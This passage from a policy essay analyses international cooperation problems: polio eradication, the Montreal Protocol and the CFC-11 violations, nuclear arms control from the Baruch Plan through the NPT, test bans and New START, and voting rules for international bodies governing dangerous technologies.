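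In Pakistan, the government wants to vaccinate against polio but does not fully control the territory where the virus survives. Ten of the country's first twelve cases in 2026 were in the north-western province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. Security restrictions there have kept vaccination teams from reaching some children, and militants have attacked health workers and their guards. In one week in November 2026, gunmen abducted a campaign supervisor and four polio workers, and others killed two police officers heading to protect a vaccination team. Militants and some clerics also falsely claim that the vaccine causes infertility.

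Afghanistan's polio problem is partly due to Taliban policy. When the Taliban were insurgents, they restricted and sometimes banned vaccination in areas they held. Since taking power in 2021 they have allowed national campaigns, and in November 2026 they set out to vaccinate about 13 million children. But in the autumn of 2024 they suspended house-to-house visits, so parents must take their children to mosques and other fixed sites. VOA's *Polio vaccination campaign begins in Afghanistan, as cases surge* (2026) quotes a former UNICEF official who says that many families cannot do this and that there are too few female vaccinators. KabulNow (2026) reports that WHO's emergency committee also blames low coverage and the limits on house-to-house campaigns. A count of participating governments would not show that the Taliban, who accept the goal of eradication, forbid the method most likely to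 achieve it.

Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that Afghan officials attribute the rise to another cause, refugees returning from Pakistan. Pakistani officials say that three recent cases in Khyber district are genetically linked to strains circulating in Afghanistan. Both may be right, since the virus crosses the border in both directions. Pakistan cut its cases from 74 in 2024 to 12 in most of 2026, but this progress will therefore not last unless Afghanistan cuts its cases too.

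Eradicating wild poliovirus would leave one more weakest-link problem. The oral vaccine contains live, weakened virus, which can spread where few people are immune and occasionally regains the ability to paralyse. GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026) lists 64 cases from one such strain in the Democratic Republic of Congo by early October. If one country kept using the live vaccine after most others had stopped vaccinating, it could reinfect them. Countries will therefore also have to coordinate when they stop using the live vaccine.

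### How the ozone treaty made joining worthwhile

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. They destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects life on Earth from ultraviolet light. A small country that kept using CFCs would do little damage by itself, but factories could move there and supply everyone else. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every member of the United Nations has since joined.

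The treaty's minimum participation clause required at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption, to ratify it before it took effect, so the members would form a large market from the start. The size of that market mattered because the treaty banned trade in CFCs, and later in some products containing them, between members and non-members, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers.

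Although a trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, Barrett argues that the threat of a ban was credible, mainly because of "trade leakage", the movement of production to countries outside the treaty. Suppose members cut their output by 100 units and factories outside expand by 60 to sell to them. World output falls by only 40, and the members lose business to those factories. If banning these imports limits the outside expansion to 10, world output falls by 90. The members then have both an environmental and a commercial reason to carry out the threat.

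Poorer countries had other reasons to hesitate. They had done little to cause the problem, and CFCs offered cheap refrigeration to people who were just beginning to afford it. The Protocol let developing countries with low consumption delay their cuts by ten years. At an interest rate of 5%, paying a cost in ten years is equivalent to paying 61% of it today, and substitutes could become cheaper in the meantime. In 1990 the members also agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' compliance costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

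An example shows how these measures work together. Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country 4 and that its own cuts bring it a benefit of 1. The table compares what the country gets from joining with what it gets from staying out. It omits the benefit from other countries' cuts, which the country receives either way.

| What is in place | If the country joins | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3 | 0 |
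| Trade restrictions that cost outsiders 2 | −3 | −2 |
| A payment of 2 to members | −1 | 0 |
| Both | −1 | −2 |
| A full payment of 4 and trade restrictions | 1 | −2 |
| No payment or restrictions, but a substitute that cuts the cost to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The restrictions and the smaller payment together bring the country in, though neither would alone. But the country still loses 1 by joining, and it joins only because the restrictions make staying out even worse, so it feels coerced. A full payment removes that grievance. Barrett similarly argues that, in the actual treaty, paying developing countries' costs helped make the threat of trade restrictions fair.

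### Who deserves the credit?

Barrett attributes participation in the ozone treaty mostly to its trade restrictions. The treaty also allowed these restrictions to be extended to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, though members never had to do so. In his view, this doesn't show that the threat was unnecessary, since a threat that works doesn't need to be carried out.

The effect of threatening to restrict trade is hard to measure, because members would impose few restrictions whether countries joined for fear of losing trade or had wanted to join anyway. Barrett's strongest evidence is the case of Russia. When it threatened not to comply, other members implicitly threatened its trade, and he says this worked. Foreign donors also paid to close Russian CFC factories, so the threat was not the only influence even in this case.

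Anomaly thinks the comparison with the Kyoto Protocol overstates how much the ozone treaty's design mattered. Kyoto had no similar trade restrictions and limited the emissions of only 38 rich countries, leaving more than 150 others without limits. But he points out that CFCs had fairly cheap and effective substitutes, while replacing fossil fuels was far more expensive. The cost of giving something up affects both what sort of treaty governments will agree to and how many will join.

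Industry's position changed with the prospect of substitutes. DuPont, an American company and the largest CFC producer, had opposed controls but endorsed international limits in 1986. A manufacturer that could sell a replacement had less to lose from a ban, and a worldwide rule would stop foreign competitors from undercutting it with CFCs.

The two explanations can both hold because countries faced different costs. Where substitutes were cheap and the expected damage was large, a government could gain by cutting ozone-depleting chemicals even if others did not. Trade restrictions and payments mattered most for bringing in governments that would otherwise have stayed out, and for keeping production from moving to their countries. China and India joined only after the agreement on the fund, which suggests that payments were decisive for at least some large countries, though the growing cost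 of staying outside the treaty could also explain the timing.

The treaty also required relatively little at first. In 1987 industrial countries promised to halve their CFC use, and the parties agreed to end it only later. The parties, who can tighten some controls by vote, repeatedly strengthened the treaty after most of the large consumers had joined, so its wide membership did not depend on keeping the terms weak.

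### The return of CFC-11

Universal membership did not guarantee compliance. The Protocol required nearly all production of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, to end by 2010. But in 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012.

Scientists detected the rise in CFC-11 emissions by measuring how fast the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere. CFC-11 breaks down slowly, at about 2% a year, while old refrigerators and insulation continue to release it. If the atmosphere holds 100 units, 2 break down each year and old equipment releases 1, the total should fall by 1. If it falls by only 0.5, someone is releasing an extra 0.5. The real calculation must also allow for changes in winds and uncertainty about old equipment, so the scientists needed several years of data to rule out an innocent explanation.

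Global measurements could show that somebody was probably making CFC-11, but not who. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan recorded high concentrations when the wind blew from eastern China. Researchers combined these readings with models of air movement and traced a large part of the global increase to that region. They could not account for all of it, partly because much of the world had no station close enough to detect local emissions. Investigators also found Chinese foam manufacturers using the banned chemical, which was cheaper than the alternatives.

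The Chinese government inspected factories, prosecuted offenders and tightened its supervision of the chemicals used to make CFC-11. By 2019 emissions had fallen sharply, globally and from eastern China. The response was quick once the violation became public, but by then the violation had continued for about six years.

Nothing suggests that China's government had decided to break the treaty. Private firms were breaking the rules to save money, and inspectors had missed them. Polio persists in Pakistan because of the same gap between a government's promise and its control of its territory, though China had far more power to close that gap. Other members did not need to impose trade restrictions. The threat of restrictions may have encouraged China to act, but so may have embarrassment and the wish to protect the many Chinese companies that were obeying the rules.

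### When one violation is too many

The ozone layer could survive a six-year delay in detecting the violation because the damage built up gradually. Suppose old equipment releases 100 units a year and illegal factories add 20 a year for six years. The extra 120 units equal a little over a year of ordinary leakage, so the violation delays recovery but does not prevent it. If a single act could cause a pandemic or some other irreversible disaster, detecting it six years later would be too late to prevent the disaster.

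Smallpox itself now poses this kind of problem. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the virus, and most people born since vaccination ended have no protection against it. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England caught smallpox and died. A laboratory in her building was working with the virus. Officials traced and vaccinated her contacts and stopped the outbreak. They had experienced staff, ready supplies of vaccine and a population with considerable immunity, all of which have declined since. Keeping smallpox eradicated therefore depends on mutual restraint among everyone who has the virus or could make it.

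The ozone treaty's methods for attracting members could still help with such a technology. Trade restrictions may work if the actors able to develop it depend on goods that members control, and payments may bring in those that would lose by forgoing it. A safe substitute would help most because it would remove much of the temptation. But a weapon valued for being more destructive than anything a rival has may have no safe substitute.

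To enforce a ban on an irreversible act, inspectors would have to detect violations much earlier. Making CFC-11 requires carbon tetrachloride, so inspectors can find illegal production before the gas reaches the atmosphere by tracking that chemical between factories. A ban on an irreversible act would need something equally traceable to monitor. Governments would also have to be able to enforce the rules throughout their territory, which neither a universal treaty nor a fund can guarantee.

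## Why has nuclear arms control never covered every state?

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, made the first proposal for controlling nuclear weapons. It would have put every dangerous nuclear activity in the world under one international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, and every later agreement has left out or failed to restrain some of the states best able to build or use nuclear weapons.

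### The Baruch Plan

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, a twelve-member body created in January 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control. The Authority would run every plant that produced fissionable material in dangerous quantities and would own the material produced. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Countries could do safer work, such as running research reactors, under its licence.

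Cheating would have been easy to recognise, because a government would have broken the rules just by possessing a uranium enrichment plant (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. Inspectors would not have had to work out what the government intended to do with the uranium.

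Baruch also wanted violators to face swift and certain punishment, which a veto in the Security Council could have blocked. He insisted that there "must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy, though he did not seek to change the veto on other matters. His main reason was that punishment had to come quickly. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

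The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its knowledge only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. According to a report from the time, the N.Z. Press Association's *RUSSIAN VIEWS ON ATOMIC ENERGY*, he wanted a treaty banning atomic weapons at once and said the veto should stay "in any circumstances".

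| | American plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first | A working system of control | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | The United States keeps them until control is effective | Their owners destroy them within three months |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority runs them | Governments keep them |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | Each state punishes violators on its own territory |

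Each sequence put one side at risk. If the agreement had collapsed after a year under the American plan, outsiders might already have surveyed the Soviet Union's uranium while the United States still had its bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs nine months before the collapse, with no inspectors to check whether the Soviet Union was building any.

The commission endorsed the American plan at the end of December 1946. Ten members voted for it and two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. Talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested a bomb of its own.

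### Was the offer ever acceptable?

Some accounts attribute the Baruch Plan's failure to its terms. Baruch started from an earlier American study, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, but the Carnegie Endowment notes that his automatic punishments went much further than the report recommended. In 1946, delegates who applauded his speech privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *international faces to the sun*. Wu (1972), in a study for the US Congress also called *The Baruch Plan*, criticises American negotiators for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to Soviet needs.

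The Soviet Union had reason to fear the Authority's voting rule. A Russian account, Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), argues that the Authority would have decided by majority and that the United States clearly held the majority. The commission's own vote supports this fear, since a government that expects to lose ten to two will see majority decisions as control by its rival.

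Others doubt that the Soviet Union would have accepted any terms. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up American bombs either. Soviet documents described by the Wilson Center show that Stalin did approve a proposal for permanent international inspection, tied to the Security Council, in November 1946. But his foreign minister had suggested it because the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for ignoring control, so it may have been a response to bad publicity.

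Truman refused any agreement that would eliminate American nuclear weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not develop its own, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The United States was rapidly demobilising its army while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and it relied on the bomb to offset the imbalance in troops.

The veto clause therefore probably did less to defeat the plan than the attention it received suggests. Removing it would have met one Soviet objection, but the Soviet Union would still have had to stop its programme and admit inspectors while its rival was armed. Whether any offer could have succeeded depends on why Stalin wanted the bomb. A credible way to disarm together might have changed his mind if he wanted it only because he expected Truman to keep his, but not if he wanted it regardless. Gromyko's recollection fits either explanation, although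 the early start of the Soviet programme suggests that Stalin did not intend to wait to see whether Truman would disarm.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain

Governments later settled for a weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear activities but does not own them. It was founded in 1957 and is now a model for some proposed AI bodies. Its inspections became central to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970.

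The treaty is a bargain between unequal groups. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and should help each other do so. All members, including the five, must also negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline.

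IAEA inspectors check a government's records of its nuclear material against what they measure at its sites. If a plant received 100 kilograms of uranium and shipped 60, they should find the other 40 there. This works only for material and sites they know about. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty while it ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, and the IAEA uncovered the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but states can choose whether to accept it.

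The NPT also lets members enrich uranium, which Baruch would have reserved for the Authority. A government can therefore come close to having bomb material without clearly breaking the treaty, and inspectors have to judge whether its purpose is peaceful.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India objected that the treaty let five countries keep weapons that it denied to everyone else. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them but does not confirm it. Because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, this one places no duty on any of the three.

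North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and later left. Article X lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice and explain its reasons, but nobody has to approve them. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. North Korea announced its withdrawal the next year, then suspended it one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

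The inspectors found the discrepancy more than a decade before the test, but the response to it failed. The withdrawal clause also let North Korea present its exit as lawful, although other members have disputed whether it was valid. Without the clause, North Korea might have remained legally bound, but that alone would not have stopped the programme. Some cautious governments might also have refused to join a treaty they could never leave.

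### Why are there only nine nuclear-armed states?

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, though many more could probably have built them. Diplomats negotiating a test ban in the 1990s listed 44 countries with nuclear weapons or the technical means to develop them, and 35 of those have none today.

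If each nuclear-armed state independently had, for illustration, a 1% chance per year of using a weapon, the annual risk of nuclear use would be 8.6% with nine such states and 22% with twenty-five. This comparison probably understates the difference, because nuclear crises arise between countries, and nine states form 36 pairs while twenty-five form 300. Incomplete compliance has therefore been valuable, even though it leaves a serious danger.

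But the treaty may not be the main reason so few states have nuclear weapons. On this view, most governments never had a strong reason to build a bomb, and those that did often gave up the effort because of their alliances. Japan, South Korea and most members of NATO rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, so they have less need for their own. The United States can also threaten to withdraw that protection. Taiwan secretly worked on nuclear weapons while it belonged to the NPT, and American pressure shut the programme down in the 1970s and again in 1988.

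South Africa also fits this view. It built six bombs, then dismantled them as the war in neighbouring Angola wound down and apartheid neared its end. It joined the NPT in 1991, after the bombs were gone. In such a case, membership reflects a decision the government has already made, much as most signatories of the Helsinki Protocol had already cut their sulphur emissions when they signed.

Alliances cannot explain every case. Argentina and Brazil were rivals with nuclear programmes, and neither relied on a nuclear guarantee. In 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's facilities, and both joined the NPT later that decade. Their case looks more like an assurance problem, which mutual inspection could solve.

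The two explanations also depend on each other. An ally can put pressure on a government only if it knows about the government's weapons programme, and inspections are one way to find out. A government that feels safe under an ally's protection may still want evidence that its neighbours are not building bombs. Because countries chose whether and when to join, comparing members with non-members cannot show how many would have built weapons without the treaty. It is safest to conclude that the treaty made restraint easier for countries already inclined towards it and had much less effect on those determined to have a bomb.

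### The test ban that all 44 must ratify

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It takes effect only when all 44 countries on a list have ratified it. Negotiators chose those countries using IAEA data, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). The list was a reasonable attempt to name every country with nuclear capability, and the ratification rule ensured that no country would have to give up testing while a rival could continue.

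It also gave each of the 44 a veto. If every country on the list had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only about 10%. At 99% each, it would be about 64%.

In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th country to ratify, but the treaty still has no binding force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine countries that are missing:

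- **Signed but not ratified:** the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel.
- **Never signed:** India, Pakistan and North Korea.
- **Ratified, then withdrew its ratification:** Russia, in 2023.

Russia said it was matching the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999. Requiring everyone to join had therefore given Russia a reason to hold out as the United States had.

The earlier test ban of 1963 needed only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to ratify it, and it took effect within months. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so the three countries moved their tests underground. France and China stayed outside the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Despite these gaps, the treaty ended most of the tests that were spreading radioactive fallout.

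If the 1996 treaty had required only 36 ratifications from the list, it would have taken effect in 2012 and bound Russia, Britain and France but not the United States or China. Russia might never have ratified on those terms. Requiring every state on the list to ratify probably made ratification easier for some governments, because they knew the treaty would not bind them before it bound their rivals.

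### Why did testing nearly stop anyway?

Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than twelve of them in the past three decades. The rate fell from about 40 a year to less than one every two years. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea is the only country to have tested this century. The other nuclear powers have kept to voluntary moratoriums.

This restraint on testing is partly self-interest. The United States has carried out more nuclear tests than any other country and can use the results in computer simulations. Experts interviewed by Losey in *Experts* (2025) agreed that if it resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. Assurance that others will not test therefore matters more to a country in that position than the threat of punishment.

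The treaty helps provide this assurance even though it is not in force. Its preparatory organisation runs a worldwide network of stations that monitor for the shock waves of an explosion and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's tests. But very small explosions are harder to identify from a distance, and inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site under the treaty until it takes effect.

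That gap became important on 30 October 2025, when President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing to be on equal terms with Russia and China. He accused both of testing in secret, which they deny. Russia also threatened to resume. By the end of August 2026 neither country had carried out its threat, but Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned that any new test could set off others and start an arms race. Voluntary restraint has lasted for decades without a binding treaty, but a government that suspects another of cheating has no agreed way to settle whether it did.

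### Nuclear agreements at the end of 2026

NPT members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only if everyone agrees. The conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row without one. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) reports that members last adopted a final document in 2010.

Negotiators at the UN nuclear nonproliferation talks weakened the text in the hope of unanimous agreement, removing much of it, but the talks still failed. An early draft referred to Iran's failure to comply with its obligations. The last version said only that Iran must never develop nuclear weapons, and members still disagreed about that. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators also dropped mention of North Korea's programme and a direct call for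 the United States and Russia to negotiate new limits on their arsenals.

Accounts differ on why the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) failed. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the failure to the deadlock over Iran. The head of Russia's delegation, interviewed in Kommersant's *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия* (2026), pointed to the actions of the United States and Israel. Six months later, members still disagreed about disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the treaty's original bargain, according to *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026). The treaty remains in force because its legal duties do not depend on the review conferences.

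Inspections in Iran, which belongs to the NPT, have almost stopped. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspectors later returned to undamaged facilities, according to TRT World's *UN nuclear inspectors return to Iran as watchdog urges deeper cooperation*, but another war began on 28 February 2026. The inspectors' only reported visit since then was to the Bushehr power plant in September.

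Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, while bombs usually need about 90%. That stockpile contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA uses 25 kilograms as its yardstick for one bomb, so further enrichment could provide enough for about ten. The agency no longer knows what has happened to the stockpile. It reported on 13 November 2026 that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons work, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

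Iran says inspections cannot resume until the United States lifts its military threat, as JNS reported in *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Whatever Iran's motive, a country that expects to be bombed has reason to hide where its nuclear material is. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The council's permanent members can still veto penalties, a power Baruch had wanted to remove.

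The United States and Russia have had no treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals since New START expired in February 2026. The treaty, signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them, and provided for inspections. Russia offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but says it received no reply, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

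New START covered only the United States and Russia, two of the nine nuclear-armed states, but they held about 90% of the world's 12,241 warheads in January 2025. Both now want more states to take part. The Trump administration wants any new agreement to include China, while Russia says it cannot ignore the arsenals of Britain and France. France is increasing its arsenal and has stopped publishing its size. Each demand has some logic, because a country that accepts limits will worry about rivals that do not. But a treaty among five countries is harder to reach than one between two, and while the United States and Russia argue over who should join, none of the five is bound by any limit on the size of its arsenal.

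In November 2026 the three largest nuclear powers were discussing a narrower shared commitment to restrict the use of artificial intelligence in their nuclear arsenals, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026). The US ambassador to NATO also raised the possibility of a new treaty covering every nuclear power, RIA Novosti reported in *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026). Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said in Sputnik's *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026) that a meeting of the three countries' leaders in China could be a starting point, but that there was no reason to expect negotiations soon.

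## When must states give up the decision itself, and to what voting rule?

Most nuclear agreements fix their rules in advance, so each government can read them before deciding whether to sign, and nobody can later tighten them for a government without its consent. Governments have good reason to prefer this arrangement, and it can work well when the forbidden act is easy to define. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, for example, did not need a voting body to keep it up to date.

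### When fixed rules fall short

Fixed rules work badly if the danger changes faster than governments can renegotiate a treaty. Suppose a treaty limits how much of some equipment a country may own, and each year better methods halve the amount a dangerous project needs. If a new limit takes five years to negotiate and ratify, the project will need only 1/32 as much equipment by then. But governments that can foresee the trend can write a falling limit into the original treaty and keep their vetoes, so they need to cede authority only over changes they cannot predict.

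A veto is also a problem if a suspected violator can use it to block a finding or penalty against itself, as Baruch warned in 1946. Excluding only the accused country from the vote would not solve this, because a single ally could still use its own veto to protect it.

The third case for ceding authority arises when one irreversible choice binds everyone. If a country releases mosquitoes carrying a gene drive, its neighbours cannot opt out, so governments cannot each follow their own judgement. Either any one government can approve a release for all, any one can block it, or approval requires the agreement of some number between one and all.

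If none of these conditions holds, a severe danger may justify strict rules and inspections, but it does not by itself require states to give up the decision.

### How often do states accept pooling or delegation?

States risk being outvoted when they pool authority, and risk creating a body that pursues its own agenda when they delegate it. Hooghe and Marks (2014) argue in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* that the two should therefore be measured separately. Across the 72 organisations they scored, pooling and delegation are almost uncorrelated. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which regulates shipping, decides many matters by simple majority but gives its staff little power. In the Andean Community, a group of South American countries, the secretariat can take members to court, but governments can still veto final decisions.

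In *From Scoring to Aggregation*, Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017) scored 76 organisations from 1950 to 2010 on six kinds of decision, from setting the budget to suspending a member. A score of 0 means that states keep full control, and 1 means that they have given it up. For pooling, a unanimous vote scores 0.33, a supermajority 0.66 and a simple majority 1. The score is lower if the decision is not binding or governments must ratify it.

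Among the 51 organisations that existed throughout 1975–2010, the average pooling score rose from 0.29 to 0.35, equivalent to replacing consensus with supermajority voting on final decisions in two of the six areas. Average delegation rose from 0.16 to 0.24. Most of this delegated power concerns preparing proposals and settling disputes. Hooghe and colleagues found only two secretariats that had ever taken final decisions.

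States are least willing to cede authority over suspending members and changing an organisation's constitution. An agreement on a dangerous technology might need these powers to punish a violator or extend its reach. One exception is the nuclear agency, the IAEA, which can suspend a member by a two-thirds vote of its board and its general conference.

An organisation's size and scope also affect whether it requires unanimity. According to Hooghe and Marks, one with three to six members typically requires it for everything, while one with worldwide membership drops it in at least two or three of the six areas. More members mean more possible vetoes, which makes unanimity a greater obstacle to decisions. Organisations that cover more policies tend to keep unanimity in more areas. One with a single task typically drops it in three or four areas, while one that covers twenty policies drops it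 in only one, probably because governments cannot foresee which of its decisions will hurt them at home.

This is mildly encouraging for proposals to govern a single technology, since states have conceded the most authority to worldwide bodies with one task. But the scores measure formal rules. The two organisations with the most pooled authority, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, are also poor guides to security because their votes on loans mainly affect the borrower rather than the countries that decide.

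*Decision-making in international organizations* finds that pooling improves organisations' decision-making performance, whereas delegation helps when outside groups have more access to the organisation. States may nonetheless be trying to avoid both. *Informal organizations over time* (2024) reports that states increasingly use informal organisations, partly because the design of these bodies limits how much authority states can delegate to them.

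### Binding decisions in practice

The Montreal Protocol lets its members tighten controls on ozone-depleting chemicals without a new treaty. Under Article 2, published by the UN Environment Programme, the secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that considers it. Members first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt the change, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after members are notified.

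The first two sets of adjustments to the Montreal Protocol each took legal effect less than a year after members adopted them. Members adopted the first set in London on 29 June 1990, and it took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). They adopted the second in Copenhagen in November 1992, and it took effect the following September, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

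Even if members never vote, a lone objector has less power to demand concessions because the others could outvote it. Members can use such a vote only to change the amount and timing of cuts to chemicals the treaty already controls. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments thus ceded authority only over the pace of a policy they had already accepted.

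IMO rules once needed ratification by two-thirds of members, which became harder to achieve as more countries joined. Since 1972 the IMO has used "tacit consent", which treats a government as having accepted a rule unless it objects by a deadline. Suppose 100 of 150 governments must ratify a rule, 90 do so promptly, and the other 60 have no objection but never get round to it. The rule fails under the old procedure but passes under tacit consent. The new procedure overcomes delay, but it stops short of a binding vote because a government can still refuse.

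In 2004, the Security Council used its power to bind every UN member when it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors. The resolution bound countries that had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and did so far faster than a new treaty could have. Governments still had to write and enforce the laws themselves, and some were much better able to do this than others. The five permanent members could also have vetoed any duty they disliked. A review for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods noted that this imbalance is one reason critics question the legitimacy of the Council's decisions.

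Under the European Union's qualified majority voting, a proposal passes only if enough countries support it and those countries together contain enough of the Union's population, so neither many small states nor a few large ones can decide alone. Most foreign policy decisions and changes to the Union's treaties still require unanimity.

European governments accepted majority voting reluctantly. In 1965 President Charles de Gaulle brought the European Economic Community to a standstill because he feared France would be outvoted on agricultural policy, which sent money to French farmers. Two decades later, Margaret Thatcher's government studied what Britain might lose if majority voting were extended. The study found the greatest risks in social and environmental policy, but recommended accepting the change because other countries' vetoes over market reform were a greater danger. Even now,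 governments often soften the effect of the rules when a decision would cause serious conflict in one country.

Removing vetoes also does not guarantee enforcement. Euro-zone countries agreed on a system for restraining one another's budgets, but it broke down when challenged in late 2003. Barrett concluded that the threat to punish violators had never been credible.

### Being outvoted or failing to decide

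Thatcher's officials were weighing two costs that James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had analysed in *The Calculus of Consent* in the early 1960s. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they ask what decision rule a rational person would choose for a group before knowing which decisions will come up. The more members must agree, the less often the group will harm that person. This harm, which they call the external cost, falls to zero under unanimity. But agreement takes more time and bargaining as the required number rises. The best rule minimises the sum of the two costs.

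Suppose a group of ten is choosing between three rules, with these expected costs to each member.

| Members who must agree | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of deciding | Total | Total if bad decisions do ten times the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 5 | 45 | 405 |
| 8 | 15 | 12 | 27 | 162 |
| 10 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Eight is the best of the three for ordinary decisions, and ten is best when the possible harm is much greater. Buchanan and Tullock similarly expect people to insist on near-unanimity before a group can take away their property rights, and to accept less demanding rules for most public services. One organisation can therefore sensibly use different rules for different decisions.

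Reaching a decision gets much harder as the voting rule approaches unanimity, because each member's consent becomes essential. If a project is worth 100 to ten members together and all must agree, any one of them can threaten to block it and demand a large share of the 100 for agreeing. If eight votes are enough, three members must hold out together to block the project, and the other seven need to win over only one of them. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, describes towns where a landowner can obtain an exception to planning rules unless 20% of the neighbouring owners object. Winning over 80% of the neighbours is far easier than winning over all of them.

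Dictatorship takes the least effort to reach a decision, but unanimity ensures that nobody is outvoted. *The Rule of Unanimity* says that a rational person would always support unanimity if reaching agreement took almost no effort.

Two features of international politics complicate this. Buchanan and Tullock assume that whoever chooses the voting rule does not know who will win future votes, but a government often has a good idea, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. Unanimity protects a country only from the group's decisions, not from what another country does while the group fails to agree.

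### How many of five members should agree?

The model of the unilateralist's curse lets us calculate the best voting rule for a risky project. With the same errors as before, each of five members has a 15.9% chance of misjudging a project whose true value is −1 or +1. Each member now votes for the project if its estimate is above zero, and all members obey the result.

The chance that at least k of the five members approve a bad project is the sum of C(5, j) × 0.159ʲ × 0.841⁵⁻ʲ over all j from k to 5, where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j members from five. The last two columns give each rule's average loss if good and bad projects are equally common and wrongly blocking a good one counts as a loss of 1.

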